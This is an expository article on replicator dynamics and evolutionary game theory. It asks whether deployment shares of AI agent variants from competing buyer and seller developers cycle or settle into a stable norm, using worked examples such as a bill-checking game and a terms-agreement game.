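# Cycling or a stable norm: what replicator dynamics predict for AI agent variants from competing developers

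## The argument for cycling and the equation behind it

The replicator equation describes how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes over time. A behaviour's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when its payoff is below it. The equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals and which economists and computer scientists later applied to people and software. It is also relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as buying, selling or negotiating with little supervision, when agents from competing developers deal with each other repeatedly.

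Suppose one developer supplies agents that buy services for businesses, and another supplies agents that sell them. Each developer runs several variants at once, where a variant is one version or configuration of an agent with a fixed way of behaving. A variant's deployment share is its fraction of all use of agents on its side of the market, and work moves towards the variants that do well. There is a short argument from the replicator equation that this selection makes the deployment shares cycle instead of leading to a common way of dealing that neither side would gain by leaving.

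### Payoffs, replies and equilibria

In an example called the checking game, a seller's agent sends a bill that is either honest or inflated, and a buyer's agent either pays it on trust or checks it first. The table shows the buyer's payoff first, then the seller's. A payoff measures how well a variant does in one encounter, on whatever scale determines whether its use grows or shrinks.

| | Seller honest | Seller inflates |
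|---|---|---|
| **Buyer trusts** | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Buyer checks** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. An honest deal is worth 3 to the buyer and 2 to the seller. If the seller inflates the bill and the buyer doesn't check it, the buyer gets 0 and the seller gets 4. Checking lowers the buyer's payoff by 1 but corrects any inflated bill, and a seller caught inflating gets 0.

A mixed state is a list of shares that sum to one, such as 60 percent trusting and 40 percent checking among the buyers' agents. A variant's payoff against a mixed state is its average payoff over the opponents it may meet. If half the sellers' agents are honest, trusting earns 3 half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average, while checking always earns 2. Checking is then the best reply, because no other choice, pure or mixed, earns more against that mix of sellers.

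A Nash equilibrium is a pair of states, one per side, in which each is a best reply to the other. The checking game has exactly one, in which two thirds of the sellers' agents are honest and half the buyers' agents trust. Trusting and checking both earn 2 against that mix of sellers, and honesty and inflating both earn 2 against that mix of buyers, so neither side gains by changing its mix. This equilibrium is interior, meaning that every variant is present and all variants within a population earn the same.

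An equilibrium is strict if each side's choice is the only best reply to the other's. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that a strict equilibrium must consist of one pure variant on each side. If a mixture is a best reply, each variant in it would earn the same on its own as the mixture does, so the mixture is not the only best reply. From here on, a norm means a strict equilibrium that the populations have reached and return to after small disturbances.

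### The replicator equation for one population and for two

Defining an equilibrium does not show whether a population would ever reach it. Biologists had already defined a stable behaviour as one that a small group of mutants cannot invade, but they had no systematic account of how a population changes when it is away from such a state. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied one in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

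The derivation takes two lines. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i and N the total, so that the share of type i is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. If nᵢ grows at rate rᵢ, then differentiating the fraction shows that xᵢ grows at rate rᵢ minus the average of all the growth rates. A share can thus fall while the absolute number rises: a variant whose use grows by 10 percent a month loses ground in a population whose total use grows by 15 percent. Taylor and Jonker then let payoff stand in for growth rate, which for pairwise encounters gives

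xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

Here xᵢ′ is the rate at which the share of type i changes, and A is the payoff table, whose entry in row i and column j is what type i earns against type j. The term (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of type i against a random member of the population, and x·Ax is the average payoff across the population. The equation assumes a very large population and random encounters. Only payoff differences between types affect how the shares move, so adding the same amount to every type's payoff against a given opponent has no effect on them.

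In this first version everyone belongs to one population and can meet anyone in it. Buyers and sellers do not fit, because they have different options and different payoffs. With one population for each role, the equation becomes a pair:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

yⱼ′ = yⱼ[(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By].

The vector x gives the shares of each variant among the buyers' agents, and y gives the shares among the sellers' agents. A holds the buyers' payoffs and B the sellers', both with buyers' variants in the rows and sellers' variants in the columns (the raised T swaps rows and columns so that the sum runs over buyers). (Ay)ᵢ is the payoff to buying variant i against the current mix of sellers' agents, and x·Ay is the average payoff over all buyers' agents. A variant gains share when it earns more than the average on its own side, and its payoff depends only on the mix of variants on the other side.

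For example, suppose that 60 percent of the buyers' agents trust and 50 percent of the sellers' agents are honest. Trusting earns 1.5 and checking earns 2, so the buyers' average is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7. The share of trusting agents changes at a rate of 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.7) = −0.12 per unit of time, and the share of checking agents at 0.4 × (2 − 1.7) = +0.12. An honest seller earns 2 and an inflating one earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the sellers' average is 2.2 and the honest share changes at 0.5 × (2 − 2.2) = −0.1. After a tenth of a time unit, about 58.8 percent of the buyers' agents trust and about 49 percent of the sellers' agents are honest.

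With two variants on each side, one number per population is enough. Write x for the trusting share of buyers' agents and y for the honest share of sellers' agents, and the checking game reduces to

x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

Trust grows when more than two thirds of sellers' agents are honest. Honesty grows when fewer than half of buyers' agents trust.

### Breeding, copying and learning

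Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983, a few years after it was introduced, using Richard Dawkins's word "replicator". In *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, Sigmund (1984) describes a replicator as anything that can give rise to an unlimited sequence of copies and that comes in variants whose properties may affect how many copies are made. By then, researchers had arrived at the same equation independently in population genetics, ecology, the chemistry of self-copying molecules and the study of animal behaviour. Sigmund also expected it to be used in models of learning and economic change.

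The mathematics doesn't require birth or death. Taylor and Jonker named two mechanisms: offspring inherit their parents' behaviour, or individuals switch to whatever is doing well. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, works out the second from the behaviour of single agents. Now and then an agent compares its payoff with that of a random member of its population. If the other earns more, the agent copies it with a probability proportional to the difference; otherwise it doesn't change. Type i then gains from each type j that earns less, at a rate of xᵢxⱼ times the gap between their payoffs, and loses by the same formula to each type that earns more. Summing over all j gives xᵢ times the difference between type i's payoff and the average, which is the replicator equation. In the example above, trusting agents meet checking ones with frequency 0.6 × 0.4 and the payoff gap is 0.5,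 so the flow from trusting to checking is 0.12, the same figure as before.

Less attentive copying can also produce the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that this happens when agents look only at their own payoff and copy whomever they meet, if their readiness to copy falls linearly as that payoff rises. In all these derivations, a behaviour spreads only from those who already have it, so a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would have done.

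Researchers also use the equation in software to search for equilibria. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of how researchers estimate games from simulations of agents, gives the one-population and two-population forms. It also describes a step-by-step version for this search, which may cycle or otherwise fail to settle.

### Where the motion can stop

A rest point is a state in which no share changes. It is stable if populations that start close to it stay close, and attracting if populations that start close to it approach it in the long run. Mathematicians call a rest point with both properties asymptotically stable. The bottom of a bowl has both properties for a marble that rolls with friction. Without friction, the marble keeps rolling around near the bottom, so the bottom is stable but not attracting.

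The so-called folk theorem of evolutionary game theory ties these notions to equilibrium. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's version it has four parts:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict equilibrium attracts and holds nearby populations.
- If a population that starts with all types present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

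None of these holds in reverse. The checking game gives a counterexample for the first. If every buyer's agent trusts and every seller's agent is honest, nothing changes, because there are no other variants to copy. But this state is not an equilibrium, because inflating agents would earn 4 where honest ones earn 2. If a few entered, they would multiply.

The second part makes norms possible, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Sandholm uses, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Universal defection is a strict equilibrium. A rare cooperator among defectors earns about 0 while they earn about 1, so cooperation dies out again, even though everyone would earn twice as much if all cooperated.

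### The argument

With these pieces the case for cycling between rival developers' agents takes five premises:

1. Each developer's variants form their own population. They gain deployment share only from each other, never from the rival's variants.
2. A variant's payoff comes from meeting the rival's variants, and the two developers' payoffs are incompatible.
3. A variant's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average of its own population.
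4. No mixed state attracts.
5. No pair of pure variants, one from each developer, is settled: at least one side always does better by switching.

Therefore the shares cycle, and no norm forms.

The first three premises describe the market and together amount to the two-population replicator equation. If the first premise were false and all the agents belonged to one pool, the one-population equation would apply, and under that equation a mixed state can be an attractor.

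The fourth premise follows from the equation and is not a further assumption about developers. Reinhard Selten had shown by 1980 that in conflicts between players in different roles, only pure strategies can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that small groups of mutants cannot invade them. For the dynamics, Hofbauer and Sigmund show correspondingly that the two-population equation preserves volume, apart from changes of speed, so a set of nearby starting points cannot shrink onto an interior state. They add that a rest point attracts and holds nearby states only if it is a strict equilibrium, so the converse of the second part of the folk theorem also holds for two populations. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) contains the same result for any number of populations. This leaves only pairs of pure variants as candidates, and the fifth premise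 rules those out.

So the population shares keep changing without settling, as the checking game shows. Suppose again that 60 percent of the buyers' agents trust and 50 percent of the sellers' agents are honest. Inflating bills earns more than honesty while more than half of the buyers' agents trust, so honesty declines. Trust also declines because too many bills are false. Once trust falls below half, inflating earns less than honesty, and honest variants begin to recover. Trust keeps falling until two thirds of the sellers' agents are honest, when checking is no longer worth its cost. Trust then recovers too, and once it passes half, inflating is again more profitable than honesty.

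An early application of the two-population equation was to a game with this structure. Dawkins had described a conflict over parental care in which males are either faithful or philandering and females are either "fast" or "coy". Coy females insist on a long courtship before mating. A child is worth 15 to each parent, raising it costs 20 in total, and courtship costs each partner 3. Coy females do best when philanderers are common, fast females when males are faithful, and philanderers when females are fast. The only equilibrium has five eighths of males faithful and one sixth of females fast. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986), in *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, credit Schuster and Sigmund with writing the equation for this game in 1981 and proving that every solution oscillates around the equilibrium.

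## What it means for two developers' payoffs to be incompatible

The argument for cycling assumes that the two developers' payoffs are incompatible and that no pair of variants is settled. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. Payoffs are incompatible in the ordinary sense whenever the best outcome for one developer is not the best for the other. That is true of most commercial relationships, including many with stable conventions.

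### Opposed interests and conflict over terms

Developer A makes the buyers' agents, and developer B makes the sellers' agents. The table lists the four combinations of variants in the checking game in cyclic order and, for each, the change that would raise one side's payoff.

| Combination | Payoffs (A, B) | Change that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, honest | 3, 2 | B inflates and gets 4 instead of 2 |
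| Trust, inflate | 0, 4 | A checks and gets 2 instead of 0 |
| Check, inflate | 2, 0 | B turns honest and gets 2 instead of 0 |
| Check, honest | 2, 2 | A trusts and gets 3 instead of 2 |

Each change leads to the next row, and the change in the last row leads back to the first. A preference graph shows these steps, with a node for each combination of variants and an arrow for each change that raises the payoff of the side making it. For the checking game, the graph is a square whose four arrows all point the same way round. The two developers have opposed interests. Every change that benefits one gives the other a reason to change in turn, so there is no pair of variants that both would keep.

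In a second example, the terms game, the agents must agree on one of two sets of terms, P or Q, before they can trade. P might be payment on delivery, which suits the buyers' developer, and Q might be payment in advance, which suits the sellers' developer. If the agents propose different terms, they don't trade and both get nothing.

| | B proposes P | B proposes Q |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposes P** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
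| **A proposes Q** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each side proposes the terms it likes best, either can gain 1 by switching to the other's terms. Once both propose P, switching alone would reduce A's payoff from 2 to 0, or B's from 1 to 0. B would prefer that both propose Q, but its agents cannot bring that about by changing only their own proposals. The same holds for A when both propose Q. In the preference graph, two arrows lead into each matching pair and none lead out, so both pairs are strict equilibria. This is a conflict over terms, because both sides want to match but disagree about which terms to match on.

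The payoffs are incompatible in both games, but only the checking game has no settled pair. In the terms game, the replicator equation allows two norms, and the starting shares determine which one emerges.

### A test for the two cases

Following arrows by hand is laborious when each developer has many variants. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a numerical test that compares how each developer's choice changes the other's incentives.

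In the checking game, trusting earns the buyer 1 more than checking if the seller is honest and 2 less if the seller inflates, so honesty raises the advantage of trust by 3. Honesty earns the seller 2 less than inflating if the buyer trusts and 2 more if the buyer checks, so trust lowers the advantage of honesty by 4. The arrows form a cycle because honesty makes trust more attractive while trust makes honesty less attractive.

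In general, let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the payoffs to A and B when A's variant i meets B's variant j. The test asks whether a single number c satisfies

c(aᵢⱼ − aᵢₗ − aₖⱼ + aₖₗ) = bᵢⱼ − bᵢₗ − bₖⱼ + bₖₗ

for every pair of A's variants, i and k, and every pair of B's variants, j and l. If it does and c is positive, the game is a rescaled partnership game, in which the two sides' incentives are those of partners with a common payoff. If c is negative, it is a rescaled zero-sum game, with the incentives of players who can gain only at each other's expense. With two variants on each side there is only one equation to satisfy, so every such game passes the test unless exactly one of the two differences is zero. The checking game has differences of 3 and −4, so c = −4/3. In the terms game both differences are 3, so c = 1.

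"Rescaled" has an exact meaning here. The payoffs must have the form

aᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ + uⱼ and bᵢⱼ = c·dᵢⱼ + vᵢ.

The numbers dᵢⱼ make up a core game that both sides play. A also receives an extra amount uⱼ that depends only on B's variant, and B receives an extra amount vᵢ that depends only on A's. Neither side can influence its own extra, so the extras do not affect anyone's best reply. The checking game has this core:

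| | Seller honest | Seller inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer trusts** | 1 | −½ |
| **Buyer checks** | 0 | 1½ |

The buyer gets the number in the table, plus 2 if the seller is honest or ½ if the seller inflates the bill. The seller gets −4/3 times the number, plus 10/3 if the buyer trusts or 2 if the buyer checks. For example, if a trusting buyer meets an inflated bill, the buyer gets −½ + ½ = 0 and the seller gets 2/3 + 10/3 = 4, as in the original game.

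The core of the checking game is a pure contest, but the whole game is not. The two sides' payoffs add up to 5 when a trusting buyer meets an honest seller and to 2 when a checking buyer meets an inflating seller. The extras account for this, because they give a buyer 1½ more when the seller is honest than when the seller inflates, and a seller 4/3 more when the buyer trusts than when the buyer checks, whatever the side receiving the extra does.

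Both sides could do better than at the equilibrium, where each earns 2. If all buyers' agents trusted and 80 percent of sellers' agents were honest, each side would earn 2.4 on average. This state would not last, because sellers' agents would still earn more by inflating than by being honest. The populations can therefore cycle even though both developers would profit from more honest dealing. Opposed interests concern what each side gains by changing its own behaviour, and they can coexist with large gains from cooperation.

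### Sorting games with two variants on each side

The signs of the two differences are not enough to predict the outcome, because one side may have a variant that is better whatever the other side does. Suppose a marketplace fined sellers so heavily that an inflated bill to a trusting buyer earned them 1.5 instead of 4. Honesty would then always be better for sellers than inflating, and trust would be the buyer's best reply to honesty, so honesty and trust would form a strict equilibrium. The differences would be 3 and −1.5, so the game would still be a rescaled zero-sum game.

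The signs determine the outcome once each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Ignoring ties, there are three possibilities. The last column shows how often each would occur if all eight payoffs were drawn independently from the same distribution.

| Best choices | Signs of the differences | Strict equilibria | Share of random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's depends on the other's | Opposite | None | 1 in 8 |
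| Each side's depends on the other's | Same | Two | 1 in 8 |
| At least one side's is always the same | Any | One | 3 in 4 |

Hofbauer and Sigmund call games in the first row cyclic and games in the second row bistable. The last column shows that opposed interests are a special condition, so anyone who predicts cycling has to establish that the condition holds in the market in question. The column does not estimate how often agents' interests are opposed, because real payoffs are not random.

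### Two games with the name "battle of the sexes"

Dawkins's conflict over parental care and a well-known game from economics are easy to confuse because both are called the "battle of the sexes", but only Dawkins's game has incompatible payoffs in the sense used here.

In Dawkins's game, a male paired with a coy female earns 2 if he is faithful and 0 if he is a philanderer. With a fast female, he earns 5 if faithful and 15 if a philanderer. A female paired with a faithful male earns 2 if she is coy and 5 if she is fast. With a philanderer, she earns 0 if coy and −5 if fast. Coyness raises the advantage of faithfulness by 12, but faithfulness lowers the advantage of coyness by 8. These effects have opposite signs and neither sex has a choice that is always better, so the game is cyclic, with c = −2/3.

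The economists' game is older. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1957 with the story of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a prize fight and the other the ballet. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses a version in which each partner gets 3 for meeting at the preferred event, 2 for meeting at the other and 0 for missing each other. Both differences are 5, and the game has two strict equilibria, like the terms game. Whether the battle of the sexes "cycles" or "has two stable outcomes" therefore depends on which game an author means.

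### Separating the aligned and conflicting parts of larger games

With three or more variants on each side, there may be no single c that satisfies every equation. Two developers' agents might have a common interest in using the same message format, for instance, and opposed interests over checking bills. Candogan and colleagues prove that any game with finitely many players and options is the sum of three parts:

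- The potential part contains the aligned interests. In a potential game, one can give each combination of variants a number, its potential, so that whenever one side changes its variant, its gain equals the change in potential.
- The harmonic part contains the conflict. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses that the players could bring on themselves by changing their own choice add up to zero at every combination.
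- The nonstrategic part contains whatever a player receives because of the others' choices, regardless of its own.

The terms game is a potential game. Its potential is 2 when the agents match on either set of terms, 1 when each side proposes its own favourite and 0 when each proposes the other's favourite. For example, if B proposes P and A switches from Q to P, A gains 2 and the potential rises by the same amount, from 0 to 2. A potential game always has at least one pair of pure variants in equilibrium, because no one can gain by leaving the combination with the highest potential. In a harmonic game, whenever one player would lose by leaving a combination, another would gain by leaving it. Candogan and colleagues show that almost all harmonic games therefore have no pure equilibrium.

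The nonstrategic part does not affect a game's equilibria, but it greatly affects how well the players do. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing this part alone can turn any game into one whose pure equilibria are exactly the pure outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another. How well two developers do is therefore a separate question from whether their agents reach a norm.

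When each side has two variants, simple arithmetic splits the game into its potential and harmonic parts. In the checking game, the side that moves gains 2, 2, 2 and 1 as we follow the arrows around the square, for a total of 7. The harmonic part must have the same gain at every step, so each step gets a quarter of the total, or 1.75. The remainders of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75 add up to zero and form the potential part. In the terms game, if we go around the square starting from the pair that matches on P, the moving side's payoff changes by −2, 2, −1 and 1. These changes add up to zero, so there is no harmonic part.

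Candogan and colleagues also work out a larger example, a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Suppose rock wins 4 from scissors and the other two wins are worth 1 each. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 2. The potential part pays a player 1 for choosing rock and −1 for choosing scissors, whatever the opponent does. The nonstrategic part pays a player 1 when the opponent chooses scissors and −1 when the opponent chooses rock. For rock against scissors, the three parts add up to the original payoff, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

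### Conflict with unequal weights

This rock-paper-scissors game has a potential part even though the players' interests are completely opposed, since one always wins what the other loses. The checking game also has a potential part. Both games have one because the definition of a harmonic game counts every possible change of strategy equally.

*No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that gives each variant a positive weight. A game is harmonic if, for some choice of weights, the weighted gains and losses from changing variants cancel at every combination. The checking game meets this definition with weights of 2 for trusting, checking and honesty and 1 for inflating. When a trusting buyer meets an honest seller, the buyer would lose 1 by changing to checking, which has weight 2, and the seller would gain 2 by changing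 to inflating, which has weight 1. The weighted loss and gain are both 2, so they cancel, as they do at the other three combinations.

Within each population, the weights are proportional to the equilibrium shares. At equilibrium, half the buyers' agents trust and two thirds of the sellers' agents are honest. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025) state in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* that any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, with the equilibrium shares as weights.

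The condition about the interior equilibrium is essential. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that some zero-sum games have strict equilibria and are even potential games. They conclude that harmonic games capture conflicting interests better than zero-sum games do. The dynamics support this choice. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* that in harmonic games with equal weights, almost every path of the replicator equation keeps returning close to its starting point.

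### How much alignment is enough for a norm

Most games have both a potential and a harmonic part, so it would be useful to know how large the potential part must be before behaviour settles. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure it with a score that they call potentialness:

potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part).

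The size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. The score is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic game with equal weights. The terms game scores 1 and the checking game about 0.2.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games at each of several sizes. They also ran a learning rule that works like a step-by-step version of the replicator equation on random games with at least one strict equilibrium. The rule rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually converged in games that scored above 0.6. The average score fell as they added players or options, which suggests that conflict matters more when developers run many variants. Even so, Bichler and colleagues cite an earlier result that the probability of a random game having at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as the game grows.

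One weakness of the score is that it depends on the relative scale of the two sides' payoffs. Doubling all of B's payoffs in the terms game changes no best reply, and under the replicator equation it only makes B's shares move twice as fast. But the score drops from 1 to about 0.76 because the gains around the square no longer cancel. Games with similar scores also differed widely in how often learning converged.

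Bichler and colleagues studied auctions, which are closer to what buying and selling agents do. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. If the bidders know each other's valuations, this auction has a very low score and no pure equilibrium, and learning does not converge. First-price and second-price auctions, in which only the winner pays, score much higher, and learning converges. When each bidder knew only its own valuation, however, the all-pay auction's score rose and a pure equilibrium appeared.

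They also varied the balance between the potential and harmonic parts of each auction. The score at which learning began to converge differed between auctions, but it was always the score at which a strict equilibrium first appeared.

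## Why a mixed equilibrium between two populations cannot attract

A theorem links convergence to strict equilibria in the two-population replicator equation. Whatever the payoffs, a mixed equilibrium never attracts and holds nearby populations. The proof uses a different scale for the shares, and the checking game is small enough to show every step.

### The checking game in log-odds

With x for the trusting share of buyers' agents and y for the honest share of sellers' agents, the equations were

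x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x),

and the only interior rest point is x = 1/2, y = 2/3. The last factor in each equation is a payoff difference: trusting minus checking for the buyers, honesty minus inflating for the sellers. The factors in front of it slow the change down when nearly all the agents on one side already behave alike.

Those factors disappear if we replace each share by its log-odds:

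u = ln(x/(1 − x)), v = ln(y/(1 − y)).

The log-odds of trust are 0 when half the buyers' agents trust and about 2.2 when 90 percent do. They grow without limit as the share approaches 100 percent, and fall without limit as it approaches zero. Since u changes by 1/(x(1 − x)) for each unit of change in x, the equations become

u′ = 3y − 2

v′ = 2 − 4x.

The value of u is therefore its starting value plus a running total of how much more trusting has earned than checking. Buyers' agents never deal with each other, so their own mix has no effect on what any of them earns. Since y depends only on v, and x only on u, this means that the speed of u depends only on v, and the speed of v only on u. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, calls systems of this form bipartite and derives their main properties from that form.

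### Why nothing in the interior attracts

In a plane with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, all points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, because u′ doesn't depend on u. This motion can slant a small patch of starting points, as a push slants a deck of cards, but it cannot change the patch's area. The same is true of the vertical motion.

In calculus, the quantity to check is the divergence, the rate at which a flow expands or contracts a small patch. Here it is

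∂u′/∂u + ∂v′/∂v = 0 + 0 = 0,

so every patch keeps its area forever. If the mixed equilibrium attracted all the points in a small disc around it, nearly the whole disc would eventually lie inside a disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. That is impossible. The same reasoning excludes an attracting loop in the interior, or any other attracting set that stays away from the edges. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

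Areas stay constant only on the log-odds scale. Measured in ordinary shares, a small patch around 60 percent trust and 50 percent honesty grows at 10 percent per time unit, and patches elsewhere shrink.

A strict equilibrium can still attract, because the populations can approach it in ordinary shares while a patch of states keeps its area in log-odds. In the terms game, let x and y be the shares of A's and B's agents that propose P. Their log-odds, u and v, change at the rates u′ = 3y − 1 and v′ = 3x − 2. When nearly everyone proposes P, these rates are close to 2 and 1, so the patch moves outwards at a steady speed. The log-odds plane has no edge, so the patch can keep moving outwards without shrinking. In ordinary shares, however, the proportion of A's agents that still propose Q falls by a factor of about 7.4 per time unit, and the proportion of B's by a factor of about 2.7.

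### No attraction does not mean cycling

The terms game also has a mixed equilibrium, at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. Near it, one combination of deviations grows at a rate of 2/3 and another shrinks at the same rate, so the area stays the same. This makes the equilibrium a saddle. Almost every path that comes near it moves away and ends at one of the two norms.

Area is thus constant in the terms game, as in the checking game, but the terms game doesn't cycle. The checking game doesn't cycle either if a marketplace fines sellers so heavily that honesty is always more profitable. The populations then converge to trust and honesty, even though the theorem still applies. The theorem only rules out places where populations could settle. To infer cycling, one also has to exclude strict equilibria and find out how the paths move, because in principle they could circle the mixed equilibrium, wander irregularly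 or drift towards the edges.

### The quantity that stays constant

For the checking game, a second calculation settles the matter. Multiply u′ by 2 − 4x and v′ by 3y − 2. Both products equal (3y − 2)(2 − 4x), so their difference is always zero. If we write u′ and v′ in terms of x and y again, that difference is the rate of change of

H = 2 ln x + 2 ln(1 − x) + 2 ln y + ln(1 − y).

H therefore stays constant along every path. We can picture H as the height of a hill above the square of possible shares. The hill's only peak is at the mixed equilibrium, and its height falls without limit towards all four edges. Its contour lines are closed curves around the peak. A path can't leave its contour, and the contour has no rest point where the path could stop, so the path goes round and returns exactly to its start. This closed orbit is one of several [kinds of cycle] that two populations can show.

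In the earlier example, which starts at 60 percent trust and 50 percent honesty, the trusting share swings between about 33 and 67 percent, and the honest share between about 46 and 83 percent. Populations that start closer to the equilibrium keep making smaller swings, and those that start further away keep making larger ones, without converging on a common path.

Small loops take about 7.7 time units. Near the equilibrium, u′ is about 2/3 of the deviation in v, and v′ is about −1 times the deviation in u, so the two oscillate with frequency √(2/3), or about 0.816, and period 2π/0.816. In one time unit, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies a variant's odds by about 2.7. If a time unit were a month, a small loop would take nearly eight months. Very wide loops take longer, because neither u nor v can change faster than 2 per time unit.

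Hofbauer warns against using standard numerical solvers for these equations, because they do not preserve such constants. The straight-line step in the earlier example, from 60 and 50 percent to 58.8 and 49 percent, lands on a slightly lower contour. Repeated steps of this kind would spiral outwards, although the true path does not. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that real disturbances also matter, because even slight noise makes the corresponding constant drift.

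A constant of this kind exists for every rescaled zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, however many variants each side has. If x̂ and ŷ are the equilibrium shares, Hofbauer and Sigmund give it as

H = c Σ x̂ᵢ ln xᵢ − Σ ŷⱼ ln yⱼ.

For the checking game, with c = −4/3, this is −1/3 times the H above, so it has the same contours. The coefficients 2, 2, 2 and 1 are also the weights that made the checking game harmonic. When c is negative, the contours near the equilibrium surround it and nearby populations stay nearby, so the equilibrium is stable but not attracting. When c is positive, as in the terms game, H is shaped like a mountain pass around the equilibrium, and its contours lead away from it.

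*Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (Alishah and Duarte, 2015) extends the result to several populations whose payoffs are summed over separate pairwise encounters. Legacci and colleagues find such a constant in every harmonic game, with any number of players.

### What the populations earn over a loop

After one full loop, u returns to its starting value, so the average of u′ = 3y − 2 over the loop is zero and the average honest share is exactly 2/3. In the same way, the average of 2 − 4x is zero and the average trusting share is 1/2. These averages are the equilibrium shares, even though the populations are almost never at the equilibrium.

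The same argument gives the average payoffs. Checking always earns 2, so the logarithm of the checking share grows at a rate of 2 minus the buyers' average payoff. This logarithm also returns to its starting value, so the buyers' payoff must average 2 over the loop. The sellers' payoff also averages 2, because honesty always earns 2.

If all the agents were trusting and honest, buyers would earn 3 and sellers 2. Compared with that state, the buyers' developer bears the entire average loss from cycling.

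The frequency of each pairing also averages to its equilibrium value over a loop. A trusting buyer's agent, for example, meets an honest seller's agent in one third of all encounters, which is 1/2 × 2/3. Data averaged over whole loops therefore look the same whether the populations cycle or stay at equilibrium. Detecting the cycle requires several measurements within a loop.

*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* gives the general argument that when two populations have a unique interior equilibrium, the time averages converge to it as long as no share comes arbitrarily close to zero. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves the same for rescaled zero-sum games among many populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in the one-population equation, time averages need not converge if a path keeps approaching the edges, where some share is zero.

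### More variants and more populations

The log-odds argument barely changes when each developer has many variants. Choose one of A's variants as a reference, with share x₀, and let uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₀) for each of the others. Then

uᵢ′ = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₀,

which depends only on the mix of B's variants. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the divergence is zero for any payoff tables. Alishah and Duarte credit Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin with the observation that the two-population equation preserves volume in this sense.

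This excludes every equilibrium in which all variants are present, but some mixed equilibria have certain variants missing. If both populations are mixed at such an equilibrium, the remaining variants form a smaller game of the same kind, in which volume is also constant. If only one population is mixed, its variants all earn the same against the other side's single variant, so changing their proportions leads to another rest point and nothing brings the population back. The same happens at a pure equilibrium if some other variant would do equally well. Only strict equilibria remain, and they attract by the folk theorem.

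Such ties could easily occur in practice. A developer might release two honest selling agents that differ only in writing style. Both are then best replies to trust, so there is no strict equilibrium, even in a marketplace where honesty is always more profitable. Hofbauer and Sigmund cover this case with strict equilibrium sets, which are groups of equilibria that contain every equally good reply to their members. Such a set attracts as a whole, but the proportions within it can vary.

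Hofbauer and Sigmund cite Ritzberger and Weibull (1995) for the extension to more than two populations, which holds for the same reason: a variant's payoff depends only on the other populations. *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games* itself concentrates on larger sets, each consisting of all the states in which only certain variants survive. It determines which of these sets attract, and shows that each attracting set contains a group of Nash equilibria that persists when the payoffs change slightly.

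The result also holds for many learning rules. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study rules under which each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned and favours the options with high totals, subject to a penalty for concentrating on one too soon. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation. Flokas and colleagues prove that all these rules preserve volume in the space of running totals, and that only strict equilibria are both stable and attracting. For penalties like the replicator equation's, they also prove that any attracting set must include at least one combination of pure variants.

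All of this requires that a variant's payoff doesn't depend on the mix within its own population. Suppose that all checking agents rely on one inspection service, which becomes slower as more of them use it. If the payoff to checking falls in proportion to its share above one half, then

u′ = 3y − 2 + k(1/2 − x),

where k measures how strongly the congestion affects them. The divergence is now −kx(1 − x), which is negative, and the same mixed equilibrium attracts for any positive k. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) likewise notes that the replicator equation can have attracting mixed states in asymmetric games. The second premise of the argument for cycling, that payoffs come from meeting the rival's variants, therefore has to hold strictly.

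### Selten's argument from invasion

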